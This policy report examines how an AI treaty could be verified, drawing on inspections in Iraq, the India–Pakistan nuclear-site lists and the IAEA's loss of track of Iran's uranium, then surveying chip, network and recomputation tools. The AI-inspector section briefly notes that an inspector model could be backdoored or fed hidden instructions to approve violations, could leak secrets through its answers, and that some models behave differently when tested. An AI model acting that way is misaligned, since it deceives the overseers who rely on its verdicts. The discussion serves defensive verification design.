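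Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. Inspectors then worked there for almost four months, and Iraq generally gave them prompt access to sites, even presidential palaces. They found no stocks of banned weapons and supervised the destruction of about 70 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than 150 kilometres.

The old gaps in the record remained. The declaration Iraq submitted that winter contained little new information about weapons, according to a UN assessment reproduced by the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC listed about 100 unresolved disarmament issues in an internal paper and grouped them into 29 clusters for publication. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

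UNMOVIC avoided a scandal like the one that had ruined UNSCOM, which counts in favour of the safeguards. Whether they made Iraq more willing to open its sites is much less clear. Saddam Hussein accused the new inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003, and he was admitting them while an invasion force gathered nearby. Nobody can tell from those four months whether he would have opened the palaces to UN employees without that threat.

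The safeguards also could not make Washington trust the results. UNMOVIC did not find weapons, and that finding turned out to be accurate. The United Nations (2006) later stated that monitoring had essentially kept Iraq from reviving its programmes while inspectors were present. But American leaders believed their own intelligence over the inspectors. A rule against passing information back to governments protects the inspected state, but it also means that a suspicious government must take the inspectors' word. The draft AI treaty would instead give Washington and Beijing the kind of information that UNMOVIC's rule was designed to withhold.

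A similar problem affects the intelligence an inspectorate receives. Gordon Oehler, who had directed the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, told Weiner that sharing secrets with UNSCOM would not work if France, China and Russia could see them. An inspectorate that keeps its members equally informed will therefore receive fewer tips about hidden sites, which its own monitoring is least likely to find.

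### A defeated country and an equal rival

Iraq had to accept inspections because it had lost a war. It had no inspectors in the United States to withdraw and few ways to retaliate when Washington misused the access. Rubin said in 1999 that the case was unique because other arms-control arrangements are voluntary, and that nobody need treat UNSCOM as a precedent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Springer reports that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all worried about the effect on future agreements.

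He was partly right, though. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, each could respond to spying by expelling the other's inspectors or by spying in the same way, so both would have more reason not to spy. Their leaders would also have less to fear personally, because inspecting a commercial data centre in Texas or Guizhou would not endanger a president. Saddam Hussein faced a foreign power that was trying to have him overthrown, and inspections of his palaces could have helped it to kill him.

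Other differences make an AI agreement harder. The United States and China have far better intelligence services than most of those that worked in Iraq, and a stolen model might be worth more to a rival than anything UNSCOM's inspectors saw. The Security Council could also put extreme pressure on Iraq, which gave up perhaps $150 billion in oil revenue and still did not give inspectors full access. Neither the United States nor China would accept terms like those, so each would have to expect enough benefit from an AI agreement to let inspectors in voluntarily. Iraq had little to gain by complying, because the United States was trying to remove its government as well as its weapons.

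## Declared nuclear sites and attack: the India–Pakistan lists and the strikes on Iran

Iraq declared its weapons because it had lost a war. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and every January since 1992 they have told each other where those sites are. Iran declared its sites to the IAEA, but Israel and the United States had made it no such promise, and in June 2025 they bombed several of the sites.

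### The agreement of 1988

*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) traces Pakistan's interest in an agreement with India to an Israeli air raid in June 1981, which partly destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor in Iraq. After the raid, Pakistan's government feared that India might attack Pakistani nuclear plants, perhaps with Israeli help. India was also worried, because Pakistan was buying American F-16s that might reach Indian reactors.

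Each side could threaten to retaliate against the other's nuclear sites. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes a meeting in Vienna in 1983 at which Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that if India struck Pakistan's nuclear sites, Pakistan would strike those in Mumbai. In December 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's sites. Their governments turned the promise into a written agreement three years later.

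The agreement is very short, with only three articles (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). Article I forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other country's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment plants and any place that holds nuclear material in any form, so the ban covers military sites as well as civilian ones. Article II obliges each side to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and again whenever anything changes. Article III deals with ratification.

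The agreement sets no limits on nuclear programmes and provides for no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry it out. India suspected that this would lead to mutual inspection, which Pakistan had long proposed, and Pakistan dropped the clause.

### What the lists leave out

Both governments keep the lists secret, and only those of 1999 have become public. Mehmood finds that they give positions in degrees and minutes, without seconds. A minute of latitude is nearly 2 kilometres, and the listed point may be some distance from the site. He calculates that the site could lie anywhere within 3 to 6 kilometres of that point. A 6-kilometre radius gives an area of 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists give only the position of a nearby town.

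An air force can use such a list to decide which areas to avoid, but not to aim at a building. Mehmood uses this to answer Julian Spencer-Churchill, a political scientist who thinks the lists could help one side plan a surprise attack. The answer works for the 1999 lists, but it is less relevant to sites that an attacker can already find in satellite pictures, for which the lists make little difference either way.

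Mehmood also argues that each government is allowed to leave sites off its list, because Article II does not explicitly require a complete one. This is a generous reading, because the clause requires each side to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no exceptions. In January 1992 a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had omitted important sites from its first list. But neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking Article II, and neither could easily prove a breach. Akhtar and Neog point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete.

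Article I still covers a site that a government leaves off its list, but the other side's pilots may not know to avoid it. Each government can therefore decide site by site whether secrecy or protection matters more.

### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* concludes that both kept the agreement. Social media users had claimed that India struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site with nuclear installations. An Indian air marshal denied it, saying, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports that the IAEA knew of no radiation leak at any Pakistani nuclear facility.

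The IAEA's statement doesn't settle whether India struck a nuclear storage site, because a bomb can hit one without causing a leak. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* notes that both governments denied such a strike. Pakistan's denial is better evidence than the IAEA's statement, because Pakistan could have embarrassed India by saying that the strike had happened.

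India and Pakistan exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, according to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed to this restraint. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a reactor could spread radioactive material across the border, so they had good reasons to hold back anyway. Mehmood believes the lists help, because planners can mark the areas as off limits and commanders would need political permission to attack them. He presumes much of this, since military plans are secret. He also thinks the agreement let both sides spend less on air defences around their nuclear sites and keep them at lower alert.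 If so, two rivals left their sites less protected because each had promised not to attack. The MAIM proposal's understandings against fortification are meant to have the same effect.

### Why no limits followed

Some of the agreement's supporters expected it to lead to limits on nuclear weapons. A 1986 US National Security Council memorandum, quoted by Mehmood, said that peace would need "some limits on the nuclear weapons programs of both countries". The Reagan administration hoped to follow the promise not to attack with a deal against making, testing or transferring nuclear weapons. In February 1989 India's foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, told parliament that the agreement was a starting point and that it left India's options as open as before.

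The two governments went on to restore a military hotline in 1990. They agreed in 1991 to announce large exercises near the border and in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests. These are confidence-building measures, and none caps either arsenal. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and by 2024 India had an estimated 172 warheads and Pakistan 170.

Mehmood's explanations have little to do with the lists. An uprising in Kashmir and unstable politics in both countries ended the early optimism in the second half of 1989. India wanted nuclear disarmament worldwide, while Pakistan wanted a regional deal, and India rejected a Pakistani plan for a five-nation conference in 1991. Pakistan also relies on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker army. In 1994 India proposed extending the promise not to attack to cities and economic targets, and Pakistan asked for troop withdrawals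 in return. India proposed it again in 1998, and Pakistan again refused, because it wanted to keep the threat to Indian cities.

The record is evidence against the hope that declarations will lead to limits if states keep making them for long enough, though it does not show that declarations get in the way of limits. To verify a cap on warheads or on the material for them, each side would have to know how much the other had produced, and neither has learned that from 35 years of exchanging coordinates. Akhtar and Neog think the agreement has lasted because it is so narrow. If they are right, a list detailed enough to support a cap might not have survived the first few crises.

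### Iran's declared sites

Iran belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges it to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. Before June 2025, inspectors inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report. Their most important task was tracking uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

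The inspectors could measure the stock but had no power to limit it. A 2015 agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief, but it began to break down after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that before the war the IAEA had "no indication" that Iran had a systematic programme to build a weapon. The agency and Western governments say that Iran had one until 2003.

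On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing that day (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*).

Israel, later joined by the United States, damaged seven of Iran's nuclear facilities and left 13 others unaffected, according to the IAEA count reported in Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. They hit the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, and a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the form used for enrichment. The strikes destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least heavily damaged the other two.

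### Did the inspections help the attackers?

Iran makes two separate accusations. The first is that the United States and Israel used the inspectors' legal powers as cover for military action. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. The timing fits the accusation, but it can't show that either government would have held back if the IAEA had found nothing wrong.

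The other accusation is that inspectors may pass on secrets. It grew stronger in November 2026, after the State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might draw inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for Washington. In a letter to the IAEA, quoted in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it insisted that no information about its programme be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. His assurance applies to future conduct and does not address what may have happened before the strikes.

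Neither news report identifies an inspector who gave away a target. The attackers had other ways to learn about the sites. Mehmood lists earlier operations that Israel and the United States reportedly carried out, including the computer virus that damaged Natanz in 2010, and Iran blames Israel for killing five of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. The newly declared plant at Isfahan is a poor example of leaked targeting data, because the IAEA says it still does not know the plant's exact location.

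The United States hardly needed a leak to learn how far Iran had got, because the IAEA's reports to its member states give the size and enrichment of Iran's uranium stock. These figures could help a government decide whether and when to attack, though not where to aim within a site. Iran's suspicions also have a precedent, since American officials admitted in 1999 that their eavesdropping through UNSCOM had given them more information than the inspectors needed.

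### How the IAEA lost track of the uranium

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June war. In early September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Inspectors then visited several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but none of the bombed ones. Later that month European governments brought back UN sanctions, partly because Iran had not resumed full cooperation. Iran responded by abandoning the Cairo agreement, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

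By November 2025 the IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium. It could no longer connect the last amount it had verified with the amount Iran then had. Even with full access, inspectors would need a long time to rebuild the record. Inspectors under the draft AI treaty would face a similar problem if they lost track of a country's chips for several months.

The second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear facilities again, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never properly began. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

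On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material to other uses. It had lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent and of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. By then about 17 of the monthly checks had not taken place. Satellite pictures show vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores 60 per cent uranium, but not what the vehicles carry.

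Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September. The Associated Press calls it the only facility they have inspected since June 2025, which conflicts with its report a year earlier about the visits in Tehran. By all accounts, the inspectors have not entered the bombed sites.

Each side blames the other for this. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy answered that holding his country responsible confused cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Grossi said in 2025 that the inspection duties "cannot be suspended under any circumstances", but he now suggests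 gradual, technical steps.

Iran might have refused because it feared another attack or because it wanted to hide the uranium. As in Iraq, an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart. Iran might also fear that showing inspectors where the uranium was would reveal a target for the next attack.

### The case for force

Supporters of the strikes can argue that bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme in a way that inspection never could. Iran built up a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium during years of inspection, and the inspectors' job was to record it. Grossi himself called the strikes of June 2025 "devastating" and said they had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get nuclear weapons. In October 2026 he added that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»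 في غياب المفتشين*.

This argument is probably right about the damaged plants. But Grossi also warned that a country with the knowledge and technology can rebuild what it has lost. His remark in October concerned the damaged facilities, and the greater worry is a small plant somewhere else, supplied from a stock that nobody can find. Mehmood also cites research suggesting that the 1981 raid on Osirak may have sped up Iraq's efforts to get a bomb.

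The comparison also makes force look a little better than it should. The 2015 cap was meant to restrain the programme, and the inspectors' job was only to check compliance with it. The cap had failed before the bombing started.

The defence official from the earlier example could call the strikes a success, at least for now, because they ruined enrichment plants. But the treaty official can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is, so he would have no reliable figure to start from if someone negotiated a new cap.

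### One declaration for immunity, targeting and limits

A declaration meant to protect a site from attack needs only the site's approximate location and a promise from potential attackers not to strike it. An attacker or a treaty inspector would want far more information. India and Pakistan exchange little more than approximate locations and that promise. Iran gave inspectors much of what they would need to verify a limit, but its sites gained no immunity from attack. International law also gave them little protection. The only nuclear sites that the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect are power stations, with exceptions, and talks in the 1980s on a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear sites produced no agreement.

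Immunity from attack can go together with limits, since a rival could promise not to attack a declared site while inspectors still count what is inside it. Targeting causes problems because it changes whether declaring a site is worth the risk. Suppose a government puts the yearly chance of an attack on a hidden site at 20 per cent. If declaring the site cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the government has a reason to declare it. If declaring it raises the chance to 30 per cent, the government will not declare it, and inspectors will have an incomplete list.

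A conditional promise might combine all three. Rivals would leave a declared site alone for as long as inspectors confirmed that it kept to an agreed limit, and could attack it otherwise. The draft AI treaty comes close to this. Such a promise would work only if rivals waited for the inspectors' findings. At Isfahan, the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to arrive. Israel had not broken a promise, because it had never agreed to wait, but another government would probably consider that timing when deciding whether to declare a second data centre.

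### The comparison with MAIM

In September 2025, three months after the strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as preemption "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wanted to distinguish it from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. The comparison is a fair description of how MAIM would work.

The aftermath is less encouraging for them, because they want rival AI projects to stay both visible and vulnerable. Iran's nuclear sites stayed vulnerable, as the strikes of 2026 showed, but the programme became much harder to see. The attackers destroyed buildings but lost track of the uranium, the part of the programme Iran could most easily move. A copy of a half-trained model would be far easier to move than 440 kilograms of uranium.

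Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that Iran is a poor test because it could not strike American nuclear plants in return, whereas the United States and China could each sabotage the other's data centres. That difference is real, but India and Pakistan could each strike the other's nuclear sites, and they agreed not to. They did so partly because they feared radioactive fallout, which sabotaging a data centre would not cause, so two AI powers might choose differently. If they did follow India and Pakistan, they would rule out the sabotage on which MAIM depends, and each could keep developing AI under the protection of the agreement, as India and Pakistan kept building warheads.

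## Inspection tools that could confirm AI limits while revealing little else

To verify an AI cap, inspectors would need far more information than India and Pakistan exchange, and after what happened to Iran, few governments would hand it over without safeguards. Several research groups are therefore building tools that would let a treaty official check what a data centre's chips have been used for without seeing the code, the data or the model's weights. They are working on four methods: counting and locating chips, measuring power and network traffic, re-running samples of the declared work, and having an AI system inspect the code and report only a verdict.

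### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method is an inventory. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of serial numbers, like the one in the draft treaty, and ask to see them. They can leave behind cameras and tamper-evident seals, which show damage if anyone opens them. In Tavland, 80 chips missing from the declared 50,000 could break the low cap within a year. An inspector who asked to see about 1,850 chips chosen at random from the register would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 80 missing.

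*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a register would take less than a year to set up, and says that inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would learn how many chips there are and where they are, and an attacker would learn the same, along with anything else the inspectors noticed during the visit.

A remote check could replace some visits. Servers in several countries send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the area. This may reveal only a chip's general location, which protects the host much as the rounded coordinates protect India and Pakistan. But the treaty official might not notice if 80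 chips moved across town. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place. They think secure versions are at least two years away. A separate tamper-proof device for existing chips might take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and install.

Less secure versions are already in use. Nvidia says its location tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and it will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to install it (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). In 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would require location tracking for exported chips (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*). An American official told Congress that a voluntary scheme at the Abu Dhabi company G42 could give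 Washington "total transparency" about who uses the company's clusters (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

All of these serve American export controls, so only Washington receives the information. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China distrusts Western verification technology, partly because American lawmakers suggested in 2025 that Nvidia's chips should allow remote disabling as well as tracking. A treaty would need a system that both countries could examine.

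### Measuring power and network traffic

The power meter described in the Tavland example measures electricity without accessing the data. Inspectors could also check network connections from outside the servers. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answers to customers are mostly short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups, so that text can get through but a large training run would be impractically slow. Inspectors would need to examine the cabling but not any code. They think this would require only small changes to existing technology.

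Inspectors can also record the traffic without reading it. Naci Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, describes how in the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A glass splitter in a fibre-optic cable sends a copy of the light to a small device called a tap, which converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but if the operator later produces the data, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. The operator keeps the data, and only the hashes leave the building. The operator also gets a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.

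The hashes are meant to stop the operator from rewriting its records later. An inspector cannot use them alone to tell a chatbot conversation from a file download, but a rival could probably work out from the number of hashes how busy the site was and when it failed. Cankaya suggests releasing the hashes in batches or at random intervals, which would hide short-term patterns but not a long outage.

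The components are ordinary. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 devices to tap and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. Building taps that two hostile governments would both trust is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes having processors that different parties trust check one another's hashes. Cankaya says the design still needs engineering tests and simulated attacks. It also applies only to known data centres, so it would not help anyone find Tavland's warehouse.

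### Re-running samples of the work

Once the hashes exist, inspectors choose some at random, and the operator brings the matching data into a sealed room containing separate computers that the host, the inspecting state and a third party each trust. Each computer checks the data against the hash, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the operator's record. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both governments receive identical copies.

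If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose Tavland secretly trained a model on 2,000 of its 50,000 declared chips and recorded the work as answers to customers. About 4 per cent of its records would be false, and 75 checks would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one record in a thousand were false, they would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the data centre, so this method could catch a training run too small for a power meter to detect.

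The repeated calculation has to match the original exactly. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the operator must also record details such as how many requests a chip was processing at once. Cankaya argues that with those details, different hardware can reproduce the result to the last digit.

If the room is secure, the inspecting state learns whether the samples were honest and within the rules, and an attacker learns nothing about the code. But the inspecting state's computer holds the host's weights and customer data in its memory, so an insecure room could expose them. Cankaya would put a room in every monitored data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets would leave the site. Ben Harack of Oxford describes an alternative, a neutral data centre under joint guard (Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*). That would keep the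 rival's computers out of the host's buildings, but it would bring secrets from many sites to one place.

A small version of this already works between organisations that broadly trust one another. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have shown that they can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data. Harack thinks the security features in current chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a determined American or Chinese attack. Cankaya would not rely on any shared chip, and in his design each government relies only on processors it made itself. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical make-up, without adding any parts, and that even an electron microscope will rarely reveal the change.

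Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let the operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. But generating them is still very slow. One chip took more than 13 minutes to prove that a medium-sized language model had processed about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments such models work with.

The newest prototypes are small. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). The startup Lucid Computing is building an 18-month test on 16 H100s. A government-funded institute will plan attacks for it without showing Lucid the plans, and the results will be published even if the tools fail. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* admits that this is "not a treaty-grade verification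 stack". It also cites an Amodo review that found that work on securing recomputation servers was not on track and that nobody had begun attacking them in tests. Amodo's head estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work on such tools full time (Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). He is asking the British government to fund the field, so he has an interest in showing that it is neglected.

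### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Re-running a calculation shows whether it took place as the operator claims, but not whether the code uses a banned training method. Finding that out requires reading the code, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested an AI system might do. The two governments would agree on a question and load the AI inspector onto computers in the sealed room. The operator would supply the files, and only the answer would leave the room.

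Cankaya describes one such protocol, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand questions would reveal at most 250 bytes. That is far too little to steal a model, but an attacker could learn from a single answer whether a backup exists at another site. The host would therefore have to approve every question as well as the form of the answer.

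Both sides would also have to trust the AI model that does the inspecting. The host needs to know that the model will not leak secrets through its choice of answers. The inspecting state needs to know that the host has neither trained the model to approve violations nor hidden instructions in the files to make it do so.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that AI offers no comparable physical signal. Even someone with a model's complete weights cannot reliably predict how it will act, and some models behave differently when tested.

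Nuclear experts have jointly built simpler devices of this kind. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead using jointly developed software on very simple hardware, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. But Cankaya writes that after three decades of trying, researchers have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. A language model and the computers it runs on are far more complex than those chips.

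To build one AI inspector together, the two governments would have to agree on its training data and code. Each would then need to check samples of the training run, perhaps with the same recomputation tools. This would require sharing some knowledge of training, which they might be reluctant to do. Instead, each could bring its own model, and they could release a verdict only when both models agreed. This would be easier to set up, but the models might often disagree about unclear cases, and people would have to look at the code after all.

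Either way, each side would want to test the inspector on cases with known answers. It might want to keep some of those cases secret so the other side could not prepare code that passed the tests while breaking the rules. Harack says a verifier might need the same secrecy for parts of the tests it runs on a rival's computations. The tests would give both governments rates of false alarms and missed violations. They could not rule out a hidden trigger that no test set off, so it would be safer to treat the inspector's verdict as a reason to investigate than as proof.

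The AI inspector is the least mature of the four tools. Scher and Thiergart say it depends on favourable developments in AI. The prototype that Cankaya describes in most detail uses records of power, memory and temperature to distinguish training from other work and to estimate a model's size. It has not had to judge a hostile government's code.

### What a visit adds to a satellite picture

These tools can protect the code, data and weights on the chips, but they cannot hide a building's location or erase what visitors learn inside it. Satellites already show where the large sites are, so the risk of allowing access comes from what else visitors learn. The table gives a rough assessment of that risk for a large data centre.

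| | What outsiders can already see | What access could add | How the host could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Substations, generators and a rough total | Which supply feeds which hall, and how long the backup lasts | Report only the total, from a meter at the site boundary |
| Cooling | Fans, towers and rough capacity | Pumps, controls and spare parts | Keep visitors out, since a cap does not require this |
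| Layout | The size and position of buildings | Positions of chips, network rooms and cables | Fix the route, although inspectors must still reach the chips |
| Routines | Deliveries and construction | Shift changes, maintenance and the response to faults | Make visits short, which rules out resident inspectors |
| Staff | Very little | Names, duties and who controls which systems | Use escorts, unless the treaty requires interviews |

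The tools that best keep data secret need much of this access. Cankaya's design requires constant monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. The inspecting state would install sensors for radio signals and sound, and both sides would inspect the taps' optical parts. He assumes that a malicious inspecting state wants to steal weights, code or data. A defence official planning sabotage might care more about the power supply and the guards' routines, which hashes do not hide.

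An inspection visit adds little to the danger of a missile strike on a large site, since Iran's drones put Amazon's buildings out of action without any help from inspectors. It adds more to the danger of covert sabotage, where an attacker needs to know which cable to cut or which employee to recruit.

Access also matters because a treaty signed soon would rely heavily on people, who cannot forget what they have seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. Baker and colleagues think that each of the six could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that cheats will probably be able to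 get around the technical ones until research has advanced substantially. The methods that depend on people need relatively little preparation, so they will be ready soonest.

Hosts can practise limiting what inspectors learn. Milton recalls that in 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A government could hold a similar exercise at one of its data centres, with its own saboteurs playing the inspectors, before admitting foreign inspectors.

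### Daley's three warnings from arms control

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better instruments will be enough. His *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and allow monitoring of them, and draws three warnings from the history of arms control.

Inspections face a transparency–security trade-off, because someone checking a training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley wants tools that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that let the host verify what they collected, kept and disclosed. Hashes and sealed rooms do much to protect information on the chips, but much less to protect information about the building and the people in it.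 Daley considers it unproven that such a separation would hold against a hostile state.

He also warns, as Vaynman did, that better monitoring can make spying easier. Compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity use. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A tool that releases only a verdict reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an intelligence agency can still gather information elsewhere.

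The tools do not address his remaining warning, that governments decide politically how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban could always point to an unlikely way of cheating and call the ban unverifiable. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument. Seventy-five checks may give a 95 per cent chance of catching Tavland, but governments would still have to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of missing it is acceptable.

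Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Tools that reveal less could slow this cycle, but only if the results also arrive in time. Recomputation checks work that the chips have already done, and Tavland's declared site could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. Daley writes that if inspectors find a violation after the operator has copied the finished model, the finding comes too late to serve as a warning.

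Daley proposes that experts from both sides test the tools together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. They would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to try, then measure what cheating each tool misses and what information it leaks. A group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its ideas in the 1996 treaty banning such tests. The process took two decades, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that. He suggests short rounds of testing that could start with national or unofficial exercises.

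## Can a threat of sabotage lead to an AI treaty, or does it block one?

Sealed rooms and network taps help only if a government lets inspectors install them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will hurry to allow this without a strong reason, and they think MAIM could give them one. Several critics reply that the threat of sabotage would not work. Some of their objections are also reasons to think the threat could make a treaty harder to reach.

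### How deterrence might turn into a treaty

At first, each country would rely on spies and hackers, and would tell its rival roughly which AI projects it would not tolerate. The rival would then have a reason to show that its data centres were harmless, because a government that was unsure might sabotage them. Inspections could gradually replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements".

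They also argue that a wary government will not halt its own AI work in exchange for a promise unless it can detect a violation and stop it. A country that had lived under MAIM for some years would already have some ability to do both.

They also think red lines can start out vague. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Rivals could make their red lines clearer over time by talking, and if talking failed, a first act of sabotage would show that a line had been crossed.

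A vague red line can help a defence official, because a rival that isn't sure where the line is may stay well back from it. It is little use to a treaty official, who has to report either compliance or a breach. SALT I never defined a "heavy" missile, so Washington had to accept the Soviet SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. To turn deterrence into a treaty, the two sides would have to agree on a numerical limit, and each could then go right up to it.

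Delaney gives another reason to expect a deal. If China feared American superintelligence enough to sabotage it, China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. Once both countries' projects were vulnerable, both would want good verification so that neither could break out in secret.

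### Abecassis's seven conditions

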